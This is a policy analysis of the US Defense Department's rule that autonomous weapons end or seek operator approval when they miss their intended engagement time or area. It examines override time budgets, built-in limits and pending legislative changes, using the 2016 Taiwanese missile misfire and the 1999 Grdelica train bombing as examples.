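# Human override of autonomous weapons that miss their intended engagement time

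## What the US rule requires when an engagement runs out of time

Some weapons can search for a target after launch and attack it without further instruction from a person. Suppose a commander sends one of them, a drone carrying a warhead, to destroy a missile launcher within twenty minutes, and the drone has not struck when the time runs out. It may still be circling the area and searching while the launcher drives off and a civilian convoy turns onto the same road. The commander approved an attack within those twenty minutes, based on what the staff knew beforehand.

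*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy usually cited as Directive 3000.09, covers this situation. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. An engagement here means the use of force against a selected target, from the decision to attack until the weapon takes effect or aborts. How much the rule achieves depends on definitions elsewhere in the directive and on several questions it leaves open.

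### The directive and its three classes of weapon

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012. It stayed in force for a decade, with one administrative update to titles and references in May 2017. Kathleen Hicks, a later Deputy Secretary, approved its replacement on January 25, 2023. The directive binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department, and it covers weapons from design to use in combat. Because it is department policy rather than a statute, the department can rewrite it.

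The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that pick their own targets. News reports often wrongly describe the directive as a ban on such weapons, or as a demand that a person control every shot. Its general requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Research Service reads this as requiring human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A weapon that misses its intended engagement time puts the decision about when to use it in doubt.

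The directive sorts weapons into classes according to who picks the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon with an added feature: operators can intervene and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

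A weapon's class does not depend on how sophisticated its software is, and the same hardware can move between classes. The July 2026 Just Security essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who watches and can step in. But according to the company's chief executive in 2023, the operator still had to approve or abort each attack. Its design and operating procedure therefore made it a semi-autonomous weapon in use, although it was capable of operating as an autonomous one. The Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, so the category is older than the current debate suggests.

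### The stop-or-ask rule in 2012 and 2023

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of the 2023 text requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a "timeframe and geographic area", and other relevant limits, consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This requirement has no official name, so this report calls it the "stop-or-ask rule". It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

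Under the rule, the commander's twenty minutes in the drone example become a limit on the engagement, which designers and operators can build into the drone as a timer or some other default. If the drone cannot strike within the limit, it either drops the attack or sends its operator a request to continue. The engagement resumes only if the operator makes a new decision to continue it. The attack is over if the operator refuses or the drone has no means of sending the request.

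The 2012 version had the same structure but differed in wording, in ways that matter for timing.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on the engagement | Time only | Time, geographic area, and other relevant environmental and operational constraints |
| What testing, training and doctrine must achieve | "ensure" that the weapon complies | "sufficient confidence" that it complies |
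| What a weapon does if it cannot comply | Terminate, or "seek" input from a human operator | Terminate, or "obtain" input from an operator |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage new targets | No equivalent provision |

The 2023 wording closes an obvious gap by limiting the area of an engagement as well as its time. A drone that struck at minute nineteen, but thirty kilometers from where the commander meant it to fight, would have met the 2012 timing rule. The same strike would break the 2023 rule, which requires the drone to stop or contact its operator before firing outside the intended area.

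The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" loosens the requirement, but the newer phrase is more realistic because no test program can prove that a weapon will never overrun its time. The directive contains no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. It does make the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere for particular weapons.

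For a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, the most consequential change is probably the smallest one, from "seek" to "obtain". Take a drone that transmits a question into a jammed channel and hears nothing. In 2012 it had sought input, and a lenient reader could conclude that it had done all it needed to do before pressing on. In 2023 it has obtained nothing. On the plain meaning of the word, silence is not permission, and the drone may not continue. The change may have been no more than a drafter's preference for a crisper verb, but a program office has to design to the words on the page. (The drafters also dropped "human" before "operator", which changes nothing, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.)

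The later version, by contrast, dropped the provision on lost communications. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not seek new targets when their link degraded or failed. Dropping this rule matters less than it might seem, because a weapon that sought new targets in that situation would not count as semi-autonomous anyway. The rule also did not address lateness, since a drone out of contact could still attack a target that an operator had picked earlier, however long ago. But it was the only explicit instruction in either version about how a weapon must behave once its link is down.

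### A weapon that stops and a person who can stop it

The stop-or-ask rule requires the weapon itself to stop or ask for human input. It covers different emergencies from an override, in which a person intervenes during the operation to stop or change what the weapon is doing.

Suppose that at minute eighteen the operator sees the convoy turn onto the launcher's road. The stop-or-ask rule will not stop the drone, because it is on time and in the right place, so only an override can prevent the strike. Or suppose that at minute twenty-one the drone is still attacking because a faulty clock has kept the rule from working. Again, the operator has to override it. But if the radio link is down, an override cannot reach the drone, and only a limit built into it before launch can stop it.

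The duty to stop or ask applies to every weapon the directive covers, but only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let operators intervene and terminate an engagement. That definition contains the directive's only standard for how quickly the override must work: "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

This standard sets the operator's time limit by when damage would become unacceptable, not by a fixed number of seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to react has enough time if the damage is a minute away, but not if it is five seconds away. That makes sense for a rule that has to cover systems as different as ship defenses and slow drones. But the glossary doesn't define "unacceptable", and the wording allows for some damage before the operator succeeds. The directive gives no figures for reaction time, warning time or signal delay.

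The definition also requires that operators be able to intervene "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. Read literally, this means that an operator must be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon even while an enemy is jamming the link used to stop it. A designer could add a second link or make the weapon stop when it loses contact, but the directive does not explain how else to meet the requirement. The drafters may have had mechanical and software faults in mind and not read the two definitions together.

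Two other provisions are similar to an override requirement but do not establish one. Every weapon's interface must provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. The department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the directive incorporates, also call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Neither provision sets a time standard, so an operator may have a clear procedure for switching a function off and still be unable to use it on a munition already in its final dive. The ethical principle also does not require a person to do the disengaging.

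An autonomous weapon with no override can therefore be lawful under the directive. Senior Pentagon officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waives that review for "urgent military need". That phrase refers to the need to get a weapon into service quickly, not to a drone running late during an attack.

### Weapons that time their own shots

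Under the directive, a weapon that controls when it fires often does not count as autonomous. The glossary lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform for itself, including tracking targets, ranking them, homing in on them, and the "timing of when to fire", as long as an operator keeps control over which targets the weapon attacks.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not go through the senior review, in which officials verify before formal development that a weapon's design will stop or obtain input when it cannot meet its limits. A semi-autonomous weapon that controls its own timing can therefore be fielded without those officials having checked how it behaves when it runs late. The stop-or-ask rule still applies to it, as do the ordinary requirements for testing and legal review.

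The exemption rests on the idea that selecting the target is the important human decision and the timing is a detail of execution. That is reasonable over a few seconds but less so over longer periods, because what the target is can change. Just Security gives an example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered to take cover. The question is whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

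The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, not a general class such as a model of tank. It does not specify how long a group still counts as the same group after it breaks up. If the swarm searches the area and attacks whichever tanks it finds, it is arguably selecting its own targets. In that case, delay alone has made a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch autonomous in practice, and nobody has reviewed it as an autonomous weapon.

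Homing munitions that lock on after launch raise a milder version of the same problem. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. That chance depends on the seeker switching on when the planners expected, so if the munition arrives late, objects they did not plan for may be in view.

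Directive 3000.09 excludes some weapons, so the stop-or-ask rule does not apply to them. The most relevant are mines. A mine may wait months or years for its target, far longer than any drone can stay in the air, and nothing in the directive limits that wait or requires human input before the mine explodes. The directive also excludes unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by wire or laser, for example), unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. Excluding munitions that a person steers is easy to defend, since someone is in control until impact. Timing offers no similar justification for excluding mines, although other rules govern them.

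### What the text leaves open

Neither version defines "timeframe", "terminate" or even "engagement" on its own. Several practical questions therefore have no answer in the text.

- Who sets the timeframe? The limits have to fit "commander and operator intentions", which refers to two people. A commander may want the launcher gone before an assault begins, while the operator is thinking of how long the battery will last. Nothing settles whose intention prevails, and nothing obliges either of them to write the limit down or enter it into the weapon.
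- How precise must it be? "Twenty minutes" qualifies, and so, it seems, does "before dark" or "while the launcher is still there". A machine can enforce the first with a clock. The last requires it to judge the situation.
- When does the clock start? It could be at launch, at the moment the weapon identifies a target, or when it begins its attack run. For a drone that circles for hours, these are very different times.
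- When is a weapon "unable" to comply? A drone that at minute ten is still fifteen minutes' flight from its target already cannot finish by minute twenty. It is unclear whether it must stop or ask at minute ten or may wait until its time is up.
- How much warning does the operator get? The interface must give "transparent feedback on system status", but there is no minimum notice. A request that arrives one second before the deadline satisfies the words of the rule.
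- What must the operator know before replying? "Additional operator input" could mean a fresh look at live video, or it could mean one press of a key.
- What follows if no answer comes? The weapon may not continue the engagement. But the text sets no limit on how long it may wait, and does not specify what terminating means for an armed drone in the air, which might fly home, ditch itself in a field, destroy itself, or go on circling until its fuel runs out.

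The rule also allows designers to build a weapon that only ever stops or one that always asks before continuing.

The directive also has a less obvious gap in how it treats lateness as an error. It mainly aims to prevent an "unintended engagement", which the glossary defines by what the weapon hits: people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, or unacceptable collateral damage. The definition does not mention time. If the drone destroys the right launcher an hour late and harms nobody else, it has broken the stop-or-ask rule without causing an unintended engagement. The glossary also says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and does not mean "never engaging targets". A test program that followed these definitions closely could track wrong targets carefully while largely ignoring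 late strikes.

The vagueness is partly deliberate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a US government white paper from August 2018, which called "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and every context. The same is true of time, since an interceptor defending a ship may have seconds to work in while a circling drone has hours, and no single limit would suit both. This is a good reason to keep numbers out of the directive, but a weaker reason not to require each program to state its own. The department might reply that the directive already requires tactics, procedures, training and doctrine for every system, and that a time limit or a default after lost contact belongs in those documents. The documents may well include these, but the directive does not require them to, and outsiders cannot easily check because much of the material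 is not public.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) The privacy group EPIC's notice *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, so the update was due by September 3.

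The memorandum contains no instructions on engagement timing, overrides or the waiver. Its general policy tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed", without specifying who takes the action or how soon. If the Pentagon applied this definition to every weapon, many weapons outside the operator-supervised class would also need something like an override. If it instead used the definition to replace that of the operator-supervised class, the directive would lose its only time standard.

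Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on. A manufacturer therefore could not keep a private off switch for a weapon it had sold.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. On July 24 Just Security still described the update as pending, and no reissued directive appears to have become public by early December, though one may exist. By law the Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and give the reasons, but this requirement does not extend to the public. The January 2023 wording on timing, overrides and waivers is the latest available.

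Congress has considered writing some of these requirements into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027 with a section on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require that systems allow human operators to supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. This goes further than the directive, which requires a means of intervention only for operator-supervised weapons. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could record overruns. As the Arms Control Association describes it, though, the draft sets no deadline by which an intervention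 must take effect.

A stronger interpretation, published in the Small Wars Journal, is that Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to codify the 2023 directive would in effect override the president's order for a new one. This is plausible for whatever the statute spells out, since the Pentagon cannot cancel a law by rewriting a directive. But the Pentagon could still revise anything the statute does not cover, which might include the wording on timing.

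The June draft is evidence of what the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted, but what the law will require depends on which of its provisions the two chambers kept in negotiations. The committee released the negotiated text on December 8, and its announcement does not mention autonomous weapons (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

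## How timing goes wrong and when an override is still possible

Whether a person can still override a weapon depends on how far its attack has gone and whether the person can act before the weapon finishes.

### Five stages and the last chance to intervene

*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), 2019) divides what an autonomous weapon does by itself into selecting targets (which includes searching for, identifying and tracking them) and attacking them. Adding activation at the start and the result at the end gives five stages.

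| Stage | What happens | What a person can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | An operator launches the weapon or switches it on, with a target profile and limits on area and time | Everything, including whether to attack at all |
| Search | The weapon compares what its sensors pick up with the profile | Recall it, or tighten its limits, if a link exists |
| Target selection | The weapon settles on an object to attack | Veto that target |
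| Attack | The weapon fires or begins its final run | Divert or disarm the munition, if it accepts commands in flight |
| Effect or abort | The warhead goes off, or the weapon breaks away | Nothing for this target, though an operator may prevent further shots |

The stages vary widely in length. A loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, may search for two hours and then complete its attack in ten seconds. A gun that defends a ship against missiles may complete the whole sequence in a few seconds.

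From one stage to the next, the operator learns more about the target but has less power to intervene. At activation, the operator can still cancel everything but does not yet know which object the autonomous weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Once the attack has begun, the operator may see the target clearly on screen but have only seconds to intervene.

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, the legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that a responsible person needs both enough information about the attack and enough ability to change the weapon's behavior as circumstances change. The person may lose either one first. McFarland also points out that armed forces have long tolerated weapons that offer little ability to intervene, since operators cannot steer some missiles in flight. The last chance to intervene with such missiles comes just before launch, even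 if the operator has good information afterward.

### Four ways to miss the intended time

A weapon attacks too early if it strikes before the commander intended any attack. On July 1, 2016, a Taiwanese patrol vessel fired a supersonic anti-ship missile, the Hsiung Feng III, around the time of a training exercise. A defense ministry source told Defense News (2016) that a crew member had switched from simulation mode to combat mode and given the missile a simulated target 74 kilometers away. The missile's own targeting system then tracked a fishing boat and hit it directly, according to a Taiwanese vice admiral cited in *Hsiung Feng III*, a profile of the missile by the think tank CSIS. The strike killed the boat's captain and injured three of the crew. The ministry's investigation blamed a series of missteps and procedural violations, according to Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident*.

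The US stop-or-ask rule did not bind Taiwan's navy, and it would have helped little because nobody intended an attack, so nobody had set a timeframe. When there is a timeframe, an attack before it begins also breaks the rule, and a designer can prevent one by keeping the warhead locked until a set time. In this case, only a person could have known that this was a drill. DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016) put the flight at about 75 kilometers, which a supersonic missile covers in less than four minutes. That person would have had to realize the mistake and get a command to the missile in that time.

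The rule fits late attacks much better. Suppose enemy troops are using a house as a command post, and a munition due there at 13:30 meets a headwind and arrives at 14:10. By then the troops have left and the family that owns the house has come back. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, describes similar cases, in which a house stops being a military objective once enemy forces no longer use it, or civilians move close to a target after someone has activated the weapon. A timer would detect the delay without human help, and the munition would have to stop or request the operator's approval to continue. Because the timer can't detect that the family has returned, the operator would have to look at the house before approving the attack.

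A timer can also leave out part of the delay if it starts too late. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the decision about when and what to strike is moving from the individual weapon to the software above it, which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. Suppose this software holds a target in a queue for thirty minutes after the reconnaissance photo, then assigns it to a munition with a new twenty-minute timer. The munition could strike fifty minutes after the photo and still be within its timer's limit. CSIS wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover this software explicitly, which would make it easier to apply the time limit to the whole sequence.

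A weapon that keeps searching after its window has closed can be dangerous even if it has not yet attacked anything. For example, a commander sends a munition that hunts radar transmitters to search from 13:00 to 14:00, while friendly bombers pass through the area, but the munition has fuel until 16:00. At 14:40 friendly troops capture an enemy radar and switch it on. The munition recognizes the signal and attacks. The ICRC uses anti-radar munitions to distinguish two kinds of predictability. Such a weapon may reliably attack only one type of radar signal, but its user still does not know which radar it will attack, or where or when.

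A working clock is enough to detect this failure. It is less clear whether the stop-or-ask rule requires the munition to stop searching at 14:00. On the natural reading it does, since the munition has not completed its engagement in time. But the rule is about ending or continuing an engagement, and a program office could argue that a munition still looking for a target has no engagement to end. Lawyers similarly disagree about when an "attack" begins under the law of war. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. SIPRI says it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone or anything in its area that fits the target profile. That reasoning also favors applying the US rule to a munition that is still searching.

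A pause can cause trouble even when the weapon is on schedule. Suppose the operator of the drone hunting the missile launcher sees an ambulance on the road and pauses the attack for one minute. When the drone resumes, the ambulance has stopped beside the launcher to pick up a casualty. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), a paper on civilian systems, describes a button that briefly interrupts an automatic system, which then switches itself back on after a preset time and signals that it has done so. An emergency stop requires a restart procedure, and people tend to avoid using it because the interruption is costly. That is a good argument for a pause button on a factory floor, but when a weapon's pause ends by itself, the attack resumes even if the operator has not approved it.

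If the drone resumes within its twenty minutes, it can still meet its limits, so the stop-or-ask rule does not apply and no timer signals a problem. Someone has to be watching the road to notice the change, unless the designers foresaw it and gave the drone a way to recognize it. The designers could also have the drone ask before it resumes.

A failing link can produce the same result without anyone pressing pause. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons whose makers add autonomy for when the connection to the operator fails. If the link drops just as the operator begins to doubt the picture of the target, such a drone may still attack based on it.

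People resume attacks on outdated assumptions too. On April 12, 1999, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia and hit a passenger train. *Grdelica train bombing* (Giugni, 2024), an Australian government case study, summarizes the findings of a committee at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The pilot noticed the train too late to divert the first bomb. The bridge was still intact, so the pilot attacked again moments later, aiming for its other end. The second bomb also hit the train. At least twelve civilians reportedly died, according to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?*. The reason for destroying the bridge had not changed, but there was now a train on it. A person, not an autonomous weapon, made both decisions to attack.

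### The time budget

An override works only if

time to notice + time to decide + link delay + time to abort < time left before harm

This comparison is the time budget, and both sides of it start when the first sign of the problem appears at the weapon or around the target.

- Time to notice is how long the operator needs, once that sign is on the screen, to understand that something is wrong. Seeing an alert is not enough.
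- Time to decide runs from that understanding until the operator commits to stopping the weapon. It includes any checking, and any call to a superior.
- Link delay is the time that signals spend in transit, counting both the picture on its way to the operator and the command on its way back.
- Time to abort runs from the command's arrival until the weapon can no longer do the damage. A munition has to turn away or disarm itself. A gun can cease fire at once, but nobody can recall the rounds already in the air.
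- Time left before harm runs from the first sign until the damage that the operator wants to prevent.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written at the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre treated the time between a failure and its correction as a key element of the risk in any autonomous system. He traced this delay to communications and to the time a person needs to understand what is going wrong and decide what to do. The ICRC similarly holds that, to supervise effectively, an operator needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a way to intervene.

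The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of real operators or weapons. The munition is 600 meters from its target and flies at 60 meters per second, so it arrives in 10 seconds. An object 3 kilometers from the defensive gun approaches it at 600 meters per second, so it arrives in 5 seconds.

| Illustrative case | Notice | Decide | Link | Abort | Total | Time left | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
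| Munition | 3 s | 4 s | 1 s | 1 s | 9 s | 10 s | Works, with 1 s to spare |
| Same munition, slower link | 3 s | 4 s | 3 s | 1 s | 11 s | 10 s | Fails by 1 s |
| Defensive gun | 3 s | 4 s | not counted | not counted | at least 7 s | 5 s | Fails by at least 2 s |

The operator makes the same correct decision in the first two cases, but two extra seconds of link delay determine whether the override works. The time budget can also be expressed as a distance. At 60 meters per second, an override that takes 9 seconds works only if the problem appears while the munition is more than 540 meters from the target. With the slower link, that distance increases to 660 meters, and the munition in the example is already closer than that.

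A better link would not help the gun's operator, who runs out of time before sending anything. Even 5 seconds overstates the time available. If the object turns out to be a friendly jet, the operator has to stop the gun before it fires, which will happen well before the jet arrives. The operator would need to see the problem when the jet was more than 4.2 kilometers away just to finish noticing it and deciding what to do. Scharre gives the more familiar example of a passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic. He writes that the wheel offers "merely the illusion of control" if the passenger isn't paying attention.

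An override that comes too late to stop the first shot may still prevent later ones, unless the weapon is a munition with a single warhead. Scharre measures a weapon's "damage potential" by how much harm it could do before someone corrects it, which depends partly on how much ammunition it carries and how fast it engages. If a faulty gun would hit one wrong target after 5 seconds and another after 10, an override that takes 9 seconds would save only the second.

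Designers who need to shorten the total may give the operator less time to decide. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, rejects control that gives the operator only a short time to veto an attack. He argues that it would strengthen people's tendency to trust the computer and "leave no room for doubt or deliberation". In the first example, the operator might stay within the time limit by stopping every attack on reflex, but would then also stop attacks that should go ahead.

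*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress guarantee people at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for operational commanders and exclusions for time-critical defense. How much this would achieve depends on when the 5 seconds begin. If they begin with the alert, the operator in these examples, who needs 7 seconds to notice it and decide, would still be deciding when the weapon started its attack. If they begin once the operator has understood the alert, 5 seconds would be enough for this operator, but the weapon would need some way to detect when the operator had understood it.

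Override times vary, so a single total can mislead. With only one second to spare, an operator who notices the problem one second late can no longer intervene. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for autonomous cyber defense, instead estimates the probability that a qualified override arrives within a set time, given the system's current state. It bases its estimates on logs of how fast people acknowledged alerts, how often the override channel was available, and who was on call. A weapons program could collect similar data in exercises. A commander would learn more from knowing that the override came in time in 80 of 100 trials than from knowing that it took 9 seconds on average.

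The time left before harm can be hard to establish even afterward. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the first Grdelica bomb was less than a second from impact when the airman guiding it saw the train. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, quoted an analysis that disputed this. In the video NATO showed, the train was visible for 2.3 seconds before the bomb struck, which implied that the train was moving at 300 kilometers per hour. If its actual speed was 100, then according to the analysis the video ran at three times normal speed and the airman had at least 6.9 seconds. That figure is an estimate because it depends on the assumed speed of the train. It is still just short of the 7 seconds that the operator in the examples takes to notice and decide, and steering the bomb away would take more time.

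### A deadline and the reason behind it

A timer enforces the setting someone entered, which may poorly reflect what the commander wanted. Three commanders could each enter 14:00 for different reasons.

Suppose three commanders each set a 14:00 deadline for an attack, but for different reasons. The first expects a civilian convoy on the road at 14:10. If the convoy passes early, at 13:50, an attack at that moment would meet the deadline but hit the civilians. If the convoy turns back, the deadline protects nobody. The second commander has infantry moving toward the target and wants no explosions near them, so the safe cutoff depends on where they are. If a minefield holds them up two kilometers short, the attack could safely continue past 14:00. The third is working to a ceasefire that begins at 14:00, so the clock time itself matters, and a strike at 14:01 would break the ceasefire however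 clear the target is. Even then, the negotiators may bring the ceasefire forward to 13:30 when the munition is already in the air.

All three weapons store the same number. Scharre compares this kind of brittleness to an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. The clock follows its setting exactly and lacks the common sense to recognize the mistake.

Better programming can solve part of the problem. Programmers could give a weapon a condition instead of a time, such as breaking off the attack if vehicles appear on the road, provided its sensors can tell a civilian convoy from a military column. But SIPRI argues that some requirements of the law of war cannot be expressed in numbers. Deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive requires a value judgment about a particular situation, while an autonomous weapon works from target profiles and sensor readings. The lawfulness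 of the attack also depends on the user's assumptions staying true after activation, and a deadline is in effect a guess about how long they will. That guess is fairly safe for a warship or an incoming missile, which is military by nature, but much less safe for a bridge or a house, which is a target only because of how the enemy uses it at the time.

An easier improvement would be to store the commander's reason along with the deadline and show it to the operator when the weapon requests more time. Suppose the weapon requests ten more minutes at 14:00. An operator who knows the deadline was set because of a convoy will check the road, while one who knows it was set because of a ceasefire will refuse. Without the reason, the operator can see that the target is still there but can't tell whether the commander still wants the attack.

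### When stopping is the mistake

Stopping a late attack can also get people killed. Suppose the commander wanted the launcher destroyed by 14:00 because an infantry company will leave cover at 14:05. The drone finds the launcher at 14:01, with no civilians nearby. If the drone stops because its time is up, it follows the stop-or-ask rule, but the company comes under rocket fire when it leaves cover.

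The rule allows the drone to ask the operator instead, who then has to notice the request, decide, and get an answer to the drone in time for it to destroy the launcher before the launcher fires. Four minutes is probably plenty. But a defensive gun would be useless if it waited for permission with a missile 5 seconds from the ship, which is presumably why Americans for Responsible Innovation would exclude time-critical defense from its minimum decision time.

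The ICRC warns that interrupting an autonomous system immediately is sometimes worse than waiting, and gives the example of an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. Braking a self-driving car to a halt on a busy highway is also dangerous. A munition that breaks off its final dive still has to come down somewhere, possibly with a live warhead.

The paper on intervenability describes intervention as a third option between shutting a system down and letting it run, and slower weapons often leave time for it. A circling drone can hold its attack and keep the launcher in view while the operator finds out whether the company has moved, as long as the hold ends with a new decision and not with a timer. The defensive gun has no time to hold, so whoever switches it to automatic has to decide beforehand whether to accept the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft or the risk of letting a missile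 through.

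## The case that control built into the weapon is enough

Some officials and writers think people control most weapons by deciding how to build, test, limit and launch them, so a weapon that reliably stops itself does not need a person standing by to stop it. For example, whoever switches a ship's defensive gun to automatic has made the important decisions before any missile appears. The US government has argued similarly at the UN weapons talks in Geneva. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote it in 2023, have made parts of this argument too. Neither claims that built-in limits are enough for every weapon.

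### Judgment before launch

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a future air-to-air missile fired where radio links do not work. A commander authorizes the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It turns on its seeker, searches with image-recognition software, and flies into the target it identifies. There is "no ability to overrule the missile after launch". Horowitz still sees enough human judgment here, because accountable people decided to use force and to use this weapon. In his view, the only difference between this missile and radar-guided missiles already in service is its smarter seeker.

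The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks, explains this reasoning by distinguishing judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. An operator who controls every function of a weapon may still exercise little judgment, if he or she just presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Conversely, sensors and computers let people set in advance when, where and how a weapon uses force, without steering it. The paper argues that taking control away from people can even serve their intentions better. Its example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. The example is less helpful than it looks, because a commander's wish to attack may change, unlike a pilot's wish not to crash.

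The argument from history is stronger. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, proposed that every attack should have a way to be quickly suspended or aborted. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, replied that nobody has ever been able to call back a thrown rock, and that the proposal would arguably outlaw whole classes of weapons dating back to the sling. They consider "fire and forget" missiles under effective control because trained operators understand how the missiles will behave and what their limits are.

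A thrown rock is in the air for seconds, so what the thrower knew on letting go is still true when it lands, but a loitering munition may search for two hours. History therefore supports weapons that nobody can recall only if something keeps the time between decision and impact short. A weapon that can stay in the air for hours needs a limit set before launch to do this. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reads the stop-or-ask rule as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

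In *Agenda item 5(a)*, a 2020 statement to the talks, the United States also argued that the law of war does not require "human control" as such. The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions, and control over the weapon is only one way to do this. Many governments disagree about how much to emphasize human control. At the 2025 talks, Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the ICRC were among the supporters of the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

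### How a weapon can limit itself

Take again the drone that has twenty minutes to destroy a missile launcher, and let the twenty minutes run from 14:00 to 14:20. Its designers could give it five mechanisms:

1. A timer. Before launch, the staff enter 14:20 as the end time. A clock time is safer than a countdown from launch, because any delay on the ground then counts against the limit. The drone also has to check that it can finish. If its final dive takes 15 seconds, it must start the dive by 14:19:45 or not at all.
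2. An area limit. The staff draw a boundary on the map, and the drone attacks only inside it. An enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals, so a cautious designer would have the drone treat an uncertain position as outside the boundary.
3. A condition that must still hold. Just before the dive, the drone checks that the object still looks like the launcher and that no other vehicle is within 50 meters. If either check fails, it breaks off, even with time left.
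4. A request for input with its own deadline. If the drone has not found the launcher by 14:18, it asks the operator for ten more minutes and allows two minutes for the answer.
5. A default. If no approval has arrived by 14:20, the drone disarms its warhead and flies to an empty field that the staff chose beforehand.

The mechanisms work better in some places than others. The United States gives the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares it to artillery fire on the same ground. An area limit works well there because nearly everything inside the boundary is military, but it is much less useful on a public road. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook proposes judging whether people keep meaningful control of a weapon by time, geography and discernment. Timers and boundaries can provide the first two, but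 discernment depends on how well the weapon identifies what its sensors detect.

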